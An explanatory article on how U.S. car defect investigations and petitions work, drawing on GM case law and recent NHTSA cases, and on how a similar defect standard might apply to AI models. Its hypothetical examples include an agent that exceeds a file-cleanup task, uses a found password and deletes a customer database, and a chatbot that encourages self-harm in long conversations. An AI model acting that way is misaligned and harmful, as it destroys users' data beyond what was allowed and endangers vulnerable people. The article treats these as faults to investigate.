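# Who should be able to trigger an official defect investigation into an AI model

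## What is a defect investigation, and what would one into an AI model examine?

A defect investigation is an official inquiry into whether a product already in use has a fault that creates an unreasonable safety risk. In the United States, the Office of Defects Investigation (ODI), part of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigates cars. ODI screens reports from the public and from manufacturers, investigates suspected faults and monitors recalls. In a recall, the manufacturer gives formal notice of a defect and offers a free remedy, usually a repair, which for software may be an update. A defect investigation covers a whole line of products, even when it starts from one crash.

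AI models, much like cars, generally reach the American and European public without an official first approving the design, and some of their faults appear only once very many people use them. Whether AI needs something like ODI, and who should be able to trigger its investigations, depends on what such an office does.

### Why the checking comes after the sale

The *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* aimed to reduce crashes, deaths and injuries, chiefly through federal safety standards. The standards set minimum performance but don't dictate design. For instance, a throttle must return to idle when the driver releases the pedal, but the manufacturer decides how. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The National Academies explain in *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* that NHTSA does not approve new systems before sale, and that a car can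 meet every standard and still have a dangerous fault. Their example is a windshield that passes the required test but shatters by itself in extreme summer heat, a fault nobody is likely to discover before the summer.

So the law also had to deal with faults that turn up in use. The 1966 Act already had a section on defects that manufacturers discovered, according to the notes in the U.S. Code (2008). Congress replaced that section through the *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974*, which required manufacturers to fix safety defects free of charge and gave any interested person a right to petition for a defect proceeding and to receive a decision.

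The Transportation Department, NHTSA's parent, was lukewarm about both additions. In a letter in the White House file *Enrolled Bill S. 355* (1974), it called the free-remedy section unnecessary because manufacturers generally paid for repairs already. It predicted that petitions would add substantially to investigators' work, since more good complaints would come in and staff would have to build a record to justify turning down the bad ones. Any right to an answer, for cars or other products, creates that need to justify refusals.

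### How a case moves through ODI

Many cases begin with a complaint, a report of a problem that the agency may use but doesn't have to answer. ODI also draws on news stories, lawsuits and the data on deaths, injuries, claims and complaints that manufacturers must regularly submit, known as early warning reporting. In 2019 the agency received 75,267 complaints, and 32,482 of them needed a closer look, according to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020).

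Screeners read the complaints daily and discard those about upholstery, bicycles or the state of the road. Investigators rank the rest on a grid of severity against frequency. Severity combines how bad the injury could be with whether a driver would notice any warning, and frequency is measured as a rate. On the generic version of the grid, a fault that could kill without warning is yellow at the lowest of five frequency levels and red from the second. A fault that causes only minor injuries never gets past yellow, however common it is. NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects And Recalls* tells car owners that no set number of reports opens a case.

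If the evidence looks strong enough, ODI opens a preliminary evaluation. It publishes a short statement of the issue and asks the manufacturer by letter for information on complaints, crashes, injuries, warranty claims, design changes and part sales. The manufacturer can present its own arguments. The National Academies gave the expected length of this stage as three months. A case may end here if the evidence is weak or the manufacturer decides to issue a recall.

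Otherwise it becomes an engineering analysis, in which investigators inspect parts, run tests, survey owners and sometimes question rival manufacturers about comparable vehicles. The National Academies describe one case involving a line of about 40,000 vehicles, in which the electronic stability control could apply the brakes when it should not, without lighting the brake lights. ODI had 58 complaints and knew of four crashes. Warranty data showed 2,424 claims for repairs to one sensor connector, where corrosion was the suspected cause. Testers simulated the fault and found that, within a certain range of sensor voltages, the car might take several seconds to detect it, when detection normally took less than one. The manufacturer recalled the vehicles. There were about forty warranty claims for every complaint, which largely explains why the letter to the manufacturer matters so much.

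When a manufacturer still declines to act, ODI takes its evidence to a panel of experts from across the agency and, if they agree, sends a recall request letter. Few cases get this far. The next step is the formal process in the statute, in which NHTSA publishes an initial decision that a defect exists, and the manufacturer and any other interested person can respond. If the agency then makes a final decision that there is a safety defect, it must order the manufacturer to notify owners and provide a remedy. The manufacturer can challenge the order in federal court, and the agency can seek to enforce it there. The agency bears the burden of proof in court.

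NHTSA issued a defect recall order in April 2026, its first in decades according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades*. The order covered a replacement air bag inflator, probably imported illegally, that burst when the bag deployed and threw metal at the driver. NHTSA's *Final Decision That Certain Frontal Driver Air Bag Inflators Contain a Safety Defect* lists twelve ruptures, which killed ten people and severely injured two.

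ODI received the first complaint on 16 June 2023. By July 2024 it had learned of four more ruptures but could not yet tell who had made the inflators, according to NHTSA's *Initial Decision That Certain Frontal Driver Air Bag Inflators Contain a Safety Defect* (2026). It opened an investigation on 21 October 2025, 28 months after the first complaint, and went straight to an engineering analysis. In December it sent questions to DTN, the Chinese company whose name the inflators' markings suggested. DTN answered in February but ignored a second set of questions. NHTSA also skipped the recall request, issued its initial decision on 2 April, allowed 15 days for comments and ordered the recall on 29 April. DTN objected that the parts might be counterfeits, and NHTSA answered that the inflators were defective whoever had made them.

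NHTSA usually follows these stages in order, but it can skip the early ones when the danger is clear. An order also doesn't guarantee a repair. This one made it illegal to sell or import the inflators, but NHTSA's *What to Know* says a traditional recall is unlikely because no list of the affected cars exists.

Nearly all recalls happen without an order. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) counts 997 for the year. The agency classes 123 of them as "influenced", meaning that the manufacturer made them at NHTSA's urging during or after an investigation. Those 123 covered about half of the 31 million vehicles and pieces of equipment recalled, so investigations matter more than a 12% share suggests. NHTSA probably played a part in some of the other 88% too, though Sidley describes them as recalls without any NHTSA involvement. In 2019 there were 966 recalls and only 88 formal investigations,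 and NHTSA attributed the gap partly to informal discussions, after which manufacturers chose to recall.

### Four things that "getting it investigated" can mean

When someone reports a problem, the agency receives information but doesn't have to act on it. Someone who triggers a decision obliges the agency to decide whether to investigate. A defect petition does this for cars, since NHTSA must grant or deny it and publish its reasons if it denies it. When the agency opens an investigation, it commits staff to a defined issue and sends the manufacturer formal questions. An order to remedy a defect binds the manufacturer, and the agency needs evidence that can hold up in court to issue one.

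In the inflator case, the complaint of June 2023 was a report. NHTSA's account mentions no petition, so it doesn't show that the agency had a deadline for deciding whether to investigate. The agency opened the case when it judged that it had enough information, and the order followed six months later. If someone had filed a petition in 2024, that person would have had a right to an answer, meaning a reasoned decision on the petition, but no right to an investigation, let alone a recall.

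### What a defect investigation is not

An accident investigation reconstructs a single event. NHTSA's Special Crash Investigations team does this work, and ODI can call on it. ODI told the National Academies that it lacked the staff for full crash investigations of its own. Accident and defect investigations can easily reach different conclusions. In a federal survey of 5,471 crashes from 2005 to 2007, investigators traced the critical event before the crash to the vehicle in about 2% of cases (weighted) and to the driver in nearly all the rest. Someone examining those crashes one at a time would see mostly driver error, while a defect shows up in what a number of crashes have in common.

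Pre-release testing tries a product under conditions the tester thought of in advance. Carmakers test their vehicles this way, and NHTSA also rates vehicles for safety and randomly checks vehicles on the market against its standards. A fault that nobody has written a test for can still get through all of these checks.

A lawsuit settles what a company owes to particular people, so a family can win damages while every other copy of the product stays in use. The Safety Act preserves such claims. Under the text in NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2013), recall remedies add to other legal rights, and meeting a federal standard does not exempt a manufacturer from liability at common law.

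### What investigators would look at in an AI model

A hypothetical chatbot answers everyday questions for millions of people. When a user mentions self-harm early in a conversation, it responds with sympathy and the number of a crisis line. In conversations that run to hundreds of messages, its replies sometimes begin to echo the user's hopelessness and eventually encourage self-harm.

In 2026, ODI opened a preliminary evaluation into a child seat whose chest clip came apart. NHTSA said the purpose was to assess the fault's "scope, root cause, and risk". An inquiry into the chatbot would assess much the same things.

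Investigators would first have to define the behaviour. In its grid, ODI counts incidents together when they appear to share a fault condition (a similar part, a similar way of failing, similar circumstances) and a consequence. For the chatbot, that might mean the same model, a conversation beyond a certain length, a user who has disclosed distress, and a reply that encourages harm. One terrible transcript would be a reason to look into the behaviour, but fifty with the same features would be much better evidence of a pattern. Investigators would also need to run long test conversations many times and count the bad replies, because a model's output varies between runs.

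The cause could lie in several places. Training may have rewarded replies that users liked, producing a model that goes along with whatever they say. The developer, the company that trained the model and makes it available, may have relied on safety instructions that lose their effect as the conversation gets longer. Or a downstream company, which builds its own product on the developer's model, may have set up the chatbot to play a devoted friend. Under the car rules, investigators could find a defect without settling which of these was the cause. NHTSA cites a 1975 appeals court ruling that a defect finding does not require identifying the underlying engineering failure. But it is hard to say who should fix the chatbot, or how, without some idea of the cause.

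The investigation would also examine which versions of the model behave this way, in which languages and downstream products, and in what share of long conversations. Calculating that share requires a figure for exposure, the amount of use against which the number of failures is measured. Outsiders can collect transcripts, but only the companies running the service are in a position to count the long conversations that went well. In the case of the corroded connector, warranty claims likewise held far more information than the complaints ODI received.

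The fix would probably be an update. Some car recalls are already handled this way, and NHTSA counts those that manufacturers remedy partly or fully over the air. An update can reach every user faster than garage repairs can, but somebody still has to check that it worked. ODI does this through a recall query, which examines whether a recall's scope or remedy was adequate. In January 2026 it opened one into General Motors engines that, according to allegations in NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ26001-01* (2026), had failed after the recall repair. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) listed 36 reports. By August ODI had an engineering analysis open on the same subject, and NHTSA's opening resume for that analysis listed 690.

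The recall query that ODI opened on 6 November 2026 into Waymo's driverless cars is a closer analogy to the chatbot case. NHTSA had identified a large number of reported incidents in which the cars passed school buses that were stopped with their red lights flashing or stop arms out, and Waymo had filed a recall the previous December. The suspected fault is in how the car behaves in a recurring situation on the road, just as the chatbot's fault is in what it writes late in a conversation. Investigators would have to test the updated chatbot in long conversations again and keep reading the complaints.

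### The AI laws that come up most

California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers much the same group of large developers. Illinois has also passed a law on developers of frontier models, the industry's term for the most capable ones.

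The European Union's AI Act sets rules for companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever those companies are based. Companies whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk have further duties. The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

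## What counts as a defect in an AI model?

The Safety Act defines a defect to include "any defect in performance, construction, components, or materials", which is circular. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, gave the word a usable meaning in three cases between the government and General Motors (GM), which lawyers call *Wheels*, *Pitman Arms* and *X-cars*. The government won only *Pitman Arms* outright. In the other two, it had trouble with the questions of whether the user was to blame and whether anything had failed at all, which would also arise over an AI model.

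### Three cases against General Motors

*Wheels*, the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), concerned an optional three-piece wheel on about 200,000 pickup trucks from 1960 to 1965. Some of the wheels broke. GM blamed overloading by owners and offered free replacements only for trucks carrying campers or other special bodies. NHTSA's predecessor ordered GM to notify the remaining owners. GM refused, and the government went to court with affidavits from 160 owners, who reported 436 failures.

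The trial judge agreed with the government that a large number of failures was a defect regardless of cause. GM argued that only failures within its specified weight limits should count. The appeals court rejected both positions and held that a vehicle or part is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation, which includes any abuse the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. The judges quoted GM's own lawyer as saying that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion". Under the court's test, failures from age and wear don't count.

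The court interpreted a "significant" number of failures to mean only more than a trivial number. It needn't be a substantial percentage of the parts made. Whether the number is significant depends on the part's failure rate, the rates for comparable parts and how much the vehicle's safety depends on the part. If a part should last as long as the truck, the government only has to show a significant number of failures, and the manufacturer must then prove that gross, unforeseeable abuse caused them. The court's example of gross abuse was loading one of these trucks to 12,000 pounds.

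The court sent the case back because some of the government's own affidavits described very heavy loads. One loaded truck weighed 9,700 pounds, though the true limit with these wheels was between 5,500 and 6,700. GM would still have had difficulty at trial, because a plate on every truck gave the maximum as 7,500 pounds and a 1965 Chevrolet brochure showed one carrying a camper and towing a motorboat.

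In *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), known as *Pitman Arms*, the D.C. Circuit considered the second half of the test, whether a defect creates an unreasonable risk. A pitman arm is part of the linkage between the steering wheel and the front wheels, and on 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs it could snap from metal fatigue. GM no longer disputed the defect but argued that the arms broke only during parking and other slow manoeuvres. Its expert predicted two more injuries and a less than 1% chance of a death among the roughly 40,000 cars still in use. The trial judge found for GM.

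The appeals court reversed the trial judge. GM had sold six times as many replacement arms for those two model years as for the years on either side, arms had failed while people were driving, and a driver loses control of the car when the arm fails. The court found that these facts established an unreasonable risk without any count of the injured.

Judge Leventhal, who had written *Wheels*, dissented in part because he thought GM deserved a chance to prove that the failures were harmless. He also distinguished the occasional "lemon", which he considered an ordinary danger of driving, from a systematic fault in a whole class of cars. NHTSA later quoted that passage as if it were the court's ruling. The passage isn't binding, but it is the clearest statement in these cases of why one bad product differs from a defective line of products.

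The government lost *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (D.C. Circuit, 1988), the *X-cars* case. NHTSA, which had over 4,000 complaints, believed that the rear wheels of GM's 1980 X-cars locked too early under braking and sent the cars into spins. Twelve drivers testified that this had happened to them more than once at modest speeds, and GM's test drivers had reported early lock-ups before the car went on sale.

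But any car will skid if the driver brakes too hard for the road. The court therefore required NHTSA to show that the skids had happened in circumstances where a car without a defect would not have skidded, and it didn't think drivers could judge that from behind the wheel. The two sides tested 302 X-cars and 528 comparable cars. No test reproduced what the drivers described, and the X-cars' brakes performed as well as those of the comparable cars or better.

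Publicity had also increased the number of complaints. NHTSA gave television networks a film of an X-car spinning, which an estimated 53 million people saw, and more reports came in over the next two weeks than in the previous three and a half years. Before the broadcast, there were only 124 complaints about the 611,651 cars with the brake designs still in use after two recalls. The court said that complaints alone might still prove a defect in another case. The government does not have to provide an engineering explanation, but a judge may count the lack of one against it.

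Some bad outputs from AI models are clearly failures, while others can't be judged from a single case. The same is true of problems with cars. A snapped steering arm has clearly failed, but a skid may be the fault of the car, the driver or the road. A model's reply that encourages a distressed person to self-harm is clearly a failure. But nobody can tell from one rejected job application whether the model failed, because the applicant may have been unsuitable.

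### Seven ruptures among 51 million inflators

A "significant number" of failures can be small relative to the number of products. In a supplemental initial decision in the Federal Register (2024), NHTSA called about 51 million air bag inflators defective after seven had ruptured in vehicles in the United States. Those ruptures had killed one person, and another person had died in Canada. That is about one U.S. rupture for every seven million inflators, although the rate per deployment must be far higher because most air bags never deploy. ARC Automotive designed the inflators and made most of them, and 13 carmakers installed them.

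Besides the seven ruptures, NHTSA had evidence about how the inflators were made. The factories joined parts of each inflator by friction welding, in which a machine spins one piece against another until the heat joins them. Waste metal from the weld can block the gas outlet, so pressure builds until the inflator bursts. Sometimes the weld itself is too weak. NHTSA found signs of one problem or the other in all seven ruptures and in 23 others during factory tests. The ruptured inflators came from different plants, production lines and periods, but the factories had all used the same welding process. NHTSA concluded that any of the 51 million inflators might burst, though it accepted that the overwhelming majority would not.

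ARC called the seven ruptures "random 'one-off' manufacturing anomalies" and said recalls of the affected production lots had dealt with them. It also argued that the Safety Act does not require that equipment never fail, according to CBT News' *U.S. officials force ARC Automotive to recall 52 million air bag inflators*. Carmakers objected that the inflators differed between vehicles and between plants, and some said none of theirs had ruptured from the cause NHTSA had identified.

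In December 2024 the agency paused its push for a recall (Krisher, 2024, *U.S. hits pause on massive recall*). It said that the objections might affect the proper scope of a recall and that it would investigate further. It does not appear to have made a final decision since.

Seven failures were enough for an initial decision, eight years after the investigation opened, but no court has ruled on whether they are enough for a recall. Twelve failures of DTN's inflators were enough for an order. In both cases the failure could kill without warning, and on ODI's grid that severity offsets low frequency.

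### How the test reached software and inattentive drivers

In an enforcement bulletin, NHTSA (2016) stated that software and later updates to it are vehicle equipment. If investigators know the root cause of a software hazard, a defect exists even when nothing has yet gone wrong on the road. NHTSA relied partly on another GM case from 1977, about carburettors that could start engine fires. The court in that case had found even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries unreasonable.

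NHTSA also wrote in the bulletin that a security vulnerability in automated safety technology is a defect if it poses an unreasonable risk, and that failing to provide secure updates can be a defect too. It left cybersecurity to later guidance but asserted that its authority covers it.

The misuse in *Wheels* was overloading trucks, and NHTSA's bulletin went further by including drivers who misunderstand or ignore the controls. One of its examples is an electronic gearshift that doesn't let drivers feel which gear is engaged, so they may get out believing the car is in park. The other is a system that drives part of the time but doesn't account for the driver being inattentive when they have to take over. Either design may be an unreasonable risk if it doesn't guard against the foreseeable mistake. The bulletin is guidance and doesn't have the force of law.

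In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, over a fault of this kind. Autosteer, the part of its Autopilot system that keeps the car in its lane, needs a driver who is watching the road. Tesla wrote in its recall notice that the feature's controls might not be prominent or extensive enough to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but sent out an update with more alerts and checks on the driver. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query, partly because updated cars were still crashing.

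The fault lay in how the car kept its driver attentive, so nobody had to show that the steering software had malfunctioned. This is the closest car safety law has come to the typical chatbot dispute, in which the developer can point to an on-screen warning and the critic can reply that everyone knows people ignore such warnings.

### What is different about a model

The test still applies when a model's output varies between runs, because NHTSA's case against ARC also concerned a risk that only occasionally turned into a failure. Investigators of a model even have an advantage, because they can put the same conversation to it thousands of times, whereas the only way to find out whether an inflator will rupture is to set it off.

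Testers may need to run thousands of conversations to reproduce a rare fault. If a model gives a harmful reply in a share *p* of long conversations, the chance that *n* independent test conversations all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in 1,000, a tester who runs 300 conversations has a 74% chance of missing the fault, and would need about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In a million real conversations, the same fault would produce about 1,000 harmful replies. So if a developer reports that it could not reproduce a complaint, an investigator should ask how many times it tried. In *X-cars*, the failure to reproduce the skids counted heavily because the testing was so extensive.

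Behaviour also depends on what people type, and developers will argue, as GM did, that users caused the problem. Under *Wheels*, the developer would have to prove it. The D.C. Circuit judged whether misuse was foreseeable by looking at experience with comparable vehicles and at what GM had told owners about their trucks. A company that markets its chatbot as a companion could hardly call long, emotional conversations unforeseeable. Banning them in the terms of use would be a weak defence, as the weight tables in GM's owner's manual were.

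The same model may run in a homework helper, a bank's customer service and a programming tool. In *Wheels*, the court said that a part could be defective in police cars, which get rougher treatment, without being defective in family cars. It also said that a manufacturer could narrow a finding by showing that the failures were confined to one distinct type of use. The carmakers made this kind of objection in the ARC case. Investigators can check directly whether a model's failures are confined to one use by trying the same conversation in several products.

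A developer may change a model, or the instructions it runs under, without telling anyone, so complaints from March and June may be about different software with the same name. X-cars also came with several brake designs, and the court's comparison depended on the complaints about the designs still on the road. The court could make that comparison because GM's records showed which brakes each car had. Someone investigating a model similarly needs a record of which version answered each conversation, and a saved copy of that version to test. Without the old version, nobody can establish whether the fault existed or whether an update fixed it.

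Car law is less helpful for harm that isn't physical. The Safety Act is about accidents, injury and death, and a hiring tool that marks down women causes none of these. There's no good reason to exclude such a tool from a definition for AI, but the definition needs a limit, or every disappointing answer would count as a defect. A reasonable limit would be serious harm of a kind the law already recognises, such as injury, unlawful discrimination, major financial loss or damage to other people's computer systems. Laws on reportable incidents set narrower or different limits for their own purposes.

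The hardest question is whether a model is working as designed. Engineers know what load a wheel should bear, but no comparable specification covers everything a chatbot might say. The *X-cars* court faced a milder version of this problem. Brakes that lock the rear wheels before the front wheels stop the car in a shorter distance but make it less stable, so GM had to trade stopping distance against stability. A developer makes a similar trade when it decides how readily a model should refuse requests, since a model that never gave dangerous advice would also refuse many innocent questions.

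Comparison with rivals helped the judges in *X-cars*, and it would help with AI models, but only when the rivals are sound. If every developer trains its models to please users, the models may all go along with a user's despair, and none would look unusual in a comparison. The failure rate of comparable parts was only one consideration in *Wheels*, and the same should be true of comparisons between models.

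### The model, the product or the deployment?

In the chatbot example, investigators could separate the possible causes by changing one thing at a time. They would run the same conversations on the model alone, then on the model with the downstream company's instructions to play a devoted friend, then on a different model with those instructions. If the replies turn harmful in all of the model's products, the defect is in the model. If they turn harmful only under the devoted-friend instructions, no matter which model is used, the defect is in the product.

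A defect can also lie in how a sound product is deployed. Suppose a clinic used a general-purpose chatbot to answer its night-time crisis line, with no nurse on call. The chatbot might behave exactly as it does elsewhere, and the fault would be the clinic's decision to use it that way.

Often the answer will be more than one of these. A model that tends mildly to agree with users may be harmless in a spreadsheet but dangerous as a companion. The Autopilot recall changed the alerts and checks on the driver and left the car's ability to steer itself in place. Car law at least makes clear who is responsible for a faulty part. NHTSA explained in the Federal Register that a defect in an originally installed part is also a defect in the vehicle, and that carmakers are generally responsible for the repairs even when a supplier made the part. A downstream company that chose the model and sells the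 product is in much the same position as the carmaker.

### A working definition

These cases support the following definition:

An AI model has a defect if it shows a repeatable behaviour that creates an unreasonable risk of serious harm in foreseeable use and results from something its developer can change.

When the fault is in a downstream product or a deployment, the same words apply to that product and the company responsible for it.

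"Repeatable" means that the behaviour would recur under similar conditions. Under the 2016 bulletin, a known cause in software is enough, even if the behaviour hasn't recurred yet. "Foreseeable use" comes from *Wheels* and includes carelessness and ordinary misuse. For "unreasonable risk", the trial judge in *X-cars* weighed how severe the harm was, how often it happened compared with the general population, and the expense and other drawbacks of reducing it, including any loss of safety. Under *Pitman Arms*, some failures are dangerous enough to qualify without an injury count.

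The last element serves the same purpose as the rule in *X-cars* that the vehicle itself must be at fault. A developer can change a model's training, its instructions, its filters and the tools it may use, but not what a swindler does with a polite, accurate business letter. No change to the model would separate the swindler's request for that letter from an honest one. Withdrawing the model altogether can't count as a change, because then the last element would exclude nothing.

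The chatbot that encourages self-harm meets the definition fairly easily. Investigators can reproduce the behaviour, people in distress predictably talk to chatbots for hours, and the harm could be fatal. Proving that a reply led to a particular death would be very difficult, but investigators would not have to, because the reply is itself the failure. They would still have to show that the reply came from the model or its product. A single transcript from a user who had spent an hour coaxing out that exact sentence would be weak evidence.

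A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. If anyone can copy a paragraph from a web forum and obtain working instructions for a poison, the misuse is foreseeable and the weakness is a defect. If the attack takes an expert several weeks, *Wheels* suggests the weakness is not a defect. The court thought a 12,000-pound load unforeseeable even though a few owners had probably tried it. But the people who overloaded their trucks mostly endangered themselves and others nearby, while one successful jailbreak might help someone hurt thousands. The severity of the harm should therefore count for more here than how few people could carry out the attack. It also matters whether the model gave the attacker anything that a library would not.

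One rejection is almost no evidence that a hiring tool is biased. A tester can submit many pairs of applications that differ only in a name or the mention of a women's sports team, and compare the scores. A consistent gap would be repeatable behaviour in the tool's intended use, and the harm would count under the broader limit suggested above, though not under the Safety Act. Whether the developer is responsible depends on where the gap arises. If it disappears when the tester removes the employer's instruction to favour people resembling current staff, the defect is in the deployment.

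An agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools, and some agents do more than anyone asked. Suppose one is asked to clear old files from a project folder, runs out of space, finds a password and deletes a customer database. The developer may call this a one-off, as ARC did. Investigators could rebuild the situation in an isolated copy of the system and run it 1,000 times. If the agent deleted the database in 20 runs, it would have a tendency that the developer could reduce by training, or by requiring a person's approval before any irreversible action. The fact that the customer left the password within reach doesn't excuse the tendency, as long as customers commonly do such things.

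### Would every mistake be a defect?

Models often misquote books and get dates wrong. They repeat these errors in foreseeable use because of how developers trained them. Developers could fairly object that a definition based on repeatable behaviour would make every model defective from the day of its release, and that an agency would receive more reports of trivial errors than it could handle.

Most of these errors fail the test for the same reason a burnt-out headlight does. The D.C. Circuit wrote in *Wheels* that manufacturers do not have to build parts that never fail, and it read "unreasonable" as calling for a common-sense balance between safety and cost. A wrong publication date seldom creates a risk of serious harm, however often it happens. Under Judge Leventhal's distinction, scattered errors with nothing in common are also closer to lemons than to a systematic fault.

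Defects are harder to define when an ordinary error can kill. Imagine a model that gives the wrong dose of a common medicine once in 50,000 answers, at random, and is still more accurate than the websites people would otherwise consult. A developer would call that an acceptable error rate. An investigator could reply that seven ruptures among 51 million air bag inflators were also rare, and that air bags save far more people than they harm. The answer probably depends on whether the developer had an affordable way to prevent the error, such as checking each dose against a reference table before showing it. If it did and didn't use it, the model is defective even at one wrong answer in 50,000.

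## How can a member of the public make the car safety agency answer?

A car owner can file a defect petition, which NHTSA must grant or deny within 120 days. An owner who sends a complaint instead may never hear how the agency assessed it.

### What a petition needs, and what follows

Section 30162 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code lets any interested person petition NHTSA for a new safety standard, or for a decision on whether to order a manufacturer to fix a defect. The petition must briefly describe the order and state facts that the filer claims make it necessary, but the filer doesn't have to prove them. Neither the statute nor NHTSA's rules require the filer to own the car or to have been harmed in it. Past filers include a consumer group and an investor who had bet against the manufacturer's shares.

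Under NHTSA's rules (*49 C.F.R. Part 552, Subpart A*), a petition must be in English, have a heading that includes the word "Petition", and give the filer's name and address. A petition sent to the wrong address still counts from the day NHTSA identifies it. If a petition lacks a required element, NHTSA treats it as ordinary correspondence and can choose whether to act on it. Brian Sparks, the investor, wrote to NHTSA in September 2019 about 110 reports of Teslas suddenly accelerating, but didn't include his name and address. According to NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021), his first valid petition came three months later.

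A senior official then carries out a technical review. Staff may rely on just the petition and what NHTSA already knows, or they may collect more information and hold a public meeting. The head of the agency then decides, and the rules allow them to consider the agency's resources, its other priorities and its chances of winning in court as well as the evidence.

If NHTSA grants the petition, ODI must promptly open an investigation. Granting the petition doesn't mean NHTSA has found a defect, and the investigation may end without a recall. If NHTSA denies the petition, it publishes its reasons in the Federal Register, the government's journal of official notices.

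### Why Congress added the right

Congress created the right to petition in October 1974 to make NHTSA move faster, according to an Associated Press review carried by Claims Journal (2014). The original House bill went much further and would have let a rejected petitioner sue, using new evidence to try to prove to a federal judge that the vehicle was unsafe and that NHTSA's inaction was exposing people to injury. A judge who agreed would have had to order NHTSA to act.

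A House committee deleted that part, as the D.C. Circuit recounted in *Center for Auto Safety v. Elizabeth H. Dole* (1987). House and Senate negotiators discussed whether anyone could go to court before NHTSA brought an enforcement case, and decided to leave that question to the courts. Petitioners therefore got a deadline and an explanation, but it was unclear whether a judge could review the explanation.

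### A petition with three videos

On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the posted speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three links to video footage. On 9 October, NHTSA opened file DP26010 on the petition, covering an estimated 1,000 cars. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists one complaint, three social media reports that came with the petition, and no crashes or injuries.

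NHTSA is reviewing whether to open a defect investigation and hasn't opened one. The headline of Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) calls this review a probe, which is easy to misread as an investigation. The agency does not appear to have announced a decision by early December. The 120 days end on 21 January 2027.

Three clips may be enough to justify asking Tesla for its records, which NHTSA can do before it decides, but they can't establish how often the cars speed. Investigators would want to know how fast each car was going, whether the automated system was driving, and whether the school-zone limit applied at that hour. They would also need a measure of exposure, such as how many times the cars had driven through active school zones. If the software missed the lower limit, other cars running it would probably do the same at similar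 signs. Under its 2016 bulletin, NHTSA could act on that risk before a car hit a child.

### The Tesla petition that NHTSA denied in 2021

Sparks asked for a recall of every Tesla Model S, Model X and Model 3 because of sudden unintended acceleration, in which a car speeds up although the driver says they didn't make it do so. He had far more reports to cite. By December 2020 he had identified 232 complaints to NHTSA, 203 of them about crashes. Reuters reported that the request covered 662,000 vehicles (Shepardson, 2021).

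Sparks, an investment adviser, also stood to gain if Tesla's share price fell. He told a reporter that he had been shorting the stock when he filed the petition, according to Automotive Report's *US safety agency rejects petition to recall Tesla vehicles*. In a blog post quoted in TTNews' *Tesla Criticizes Acceleration Petition Filed to NHTSA*, Tesla called the petition "completely false" and said a short seller had brought it.

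The law doesn't require petitioners to explain their motives, and NHTSA didn't need to know them because it could check the claim against the cars' own data. Teslas log speed and pedal positions, and a separate recorder saves the last few seconds before a crash. ODI asked Tesla for crash data and service histories. It reviewed the 203 crashes Sparks had identified and 14 more, and had data or video for 118 of the 217.

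ODI set aside six crashes as unrelated. The other 211 all happened where a driver would normally be braking, and 86% were in parking lots, driveways and similar places. According to the logs, the accelerator was at least 85% of the way down in 97% of the sudden-acceleration crashes ODI reviewed. In 90% the driver did not brake, and in the rest the driver braked less than a second before impact. About half of the crashes came in the driver's first six months with the car. ODI concluded that drivers had pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake.

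One of Sparks's examples was a parked Model S that moved with nobody inside, so the driver could not have pressed the wrong pedal. But the logs showed that the car was off and its motors were producing no torque. It was on a sloping driveway in fresh snow, and ODI thought it had most likely slid.

Sparks also sent in a paper by Ronald Belt, who argued that a faulty brake light switch could make the brake pedal act like an accelerator. ODI found that Belt had relied on a crash report in which Tesla's reporting software had reversed the sign of the acceleration figures, so a car that was speeding up appeared to be slowing down. Tesla confirmed the error and said it had corrected it.

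The evidence for pedal error is strong, but it has gaps. ODI had no crash data for 99 of the 217 crashes, and it depended on Tesla for the logs. In the one crash the notice analyses in detail, the log, the recorder and a video mostly agreed, but the recorder missed the driver's late braking. Tesla said it couldn't investigate why without an original copy of the recorder's report.

Pedal error doesn't rule out a defect if the car's design makes the mistake more likely. NHTSA addressed this possibility in one sentence, saying it had no evidence that the design did so.

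Costas Lakafossis took up that point in a petition that NHTSA received in March 2023. Teslas slow down when the driver eases off the accelerator, so drivers can do much of their driving with one pedal. Lakafossis argued that such differences from petrol cars encourage drivers to press the wrong pedal. He wanted Tesla to make drivers occasionally take their foot off the pedals, and to make them press the brake before coming to a complete stop.

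NHTSA denied this petition too, in March 2026. It explained in *Defect Petition Interlock Request* (2026) that one-pedal driving is common in electric cars, that only a handful of collisions might fit the allegation, and that the cars in those collisions had done what their drivers told them to. It also knew of no evidence that the proposed change would have prevented the incidents. These are respectable reasons for not opening an investigation, but a car that obeys its driver perfectly could still have controls that confuse people. The best answer to Lakafossis would have been to compare the rate of pedal errors in Teslas with the rate in other cars, which the summary doesn't do.

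### What a reasoned denial is worth

No Tesla owner could have collected the logs from all those crashes. Sparks's petition led NHTSA to obtain them and publish what they showed, so the public benefited even though he lost. Sparks accepted the result, saying, "If the NHTSA says there's no defect, I consider the matter settled."

Other people disputed the 2021 denial, and NHTSA's published reasons gave them specific claims to challenge. Besides Lakafossis's petition, NHTSA opened a file in 2023 on a request to re-evaluate the denial, based on a theory about heavy demands on the cars' 12-volt electrical system. A denial doesn't prevent re-evaluation. NHTSA wrote in 2021 that it could still act, or find a defect, if new information came in.

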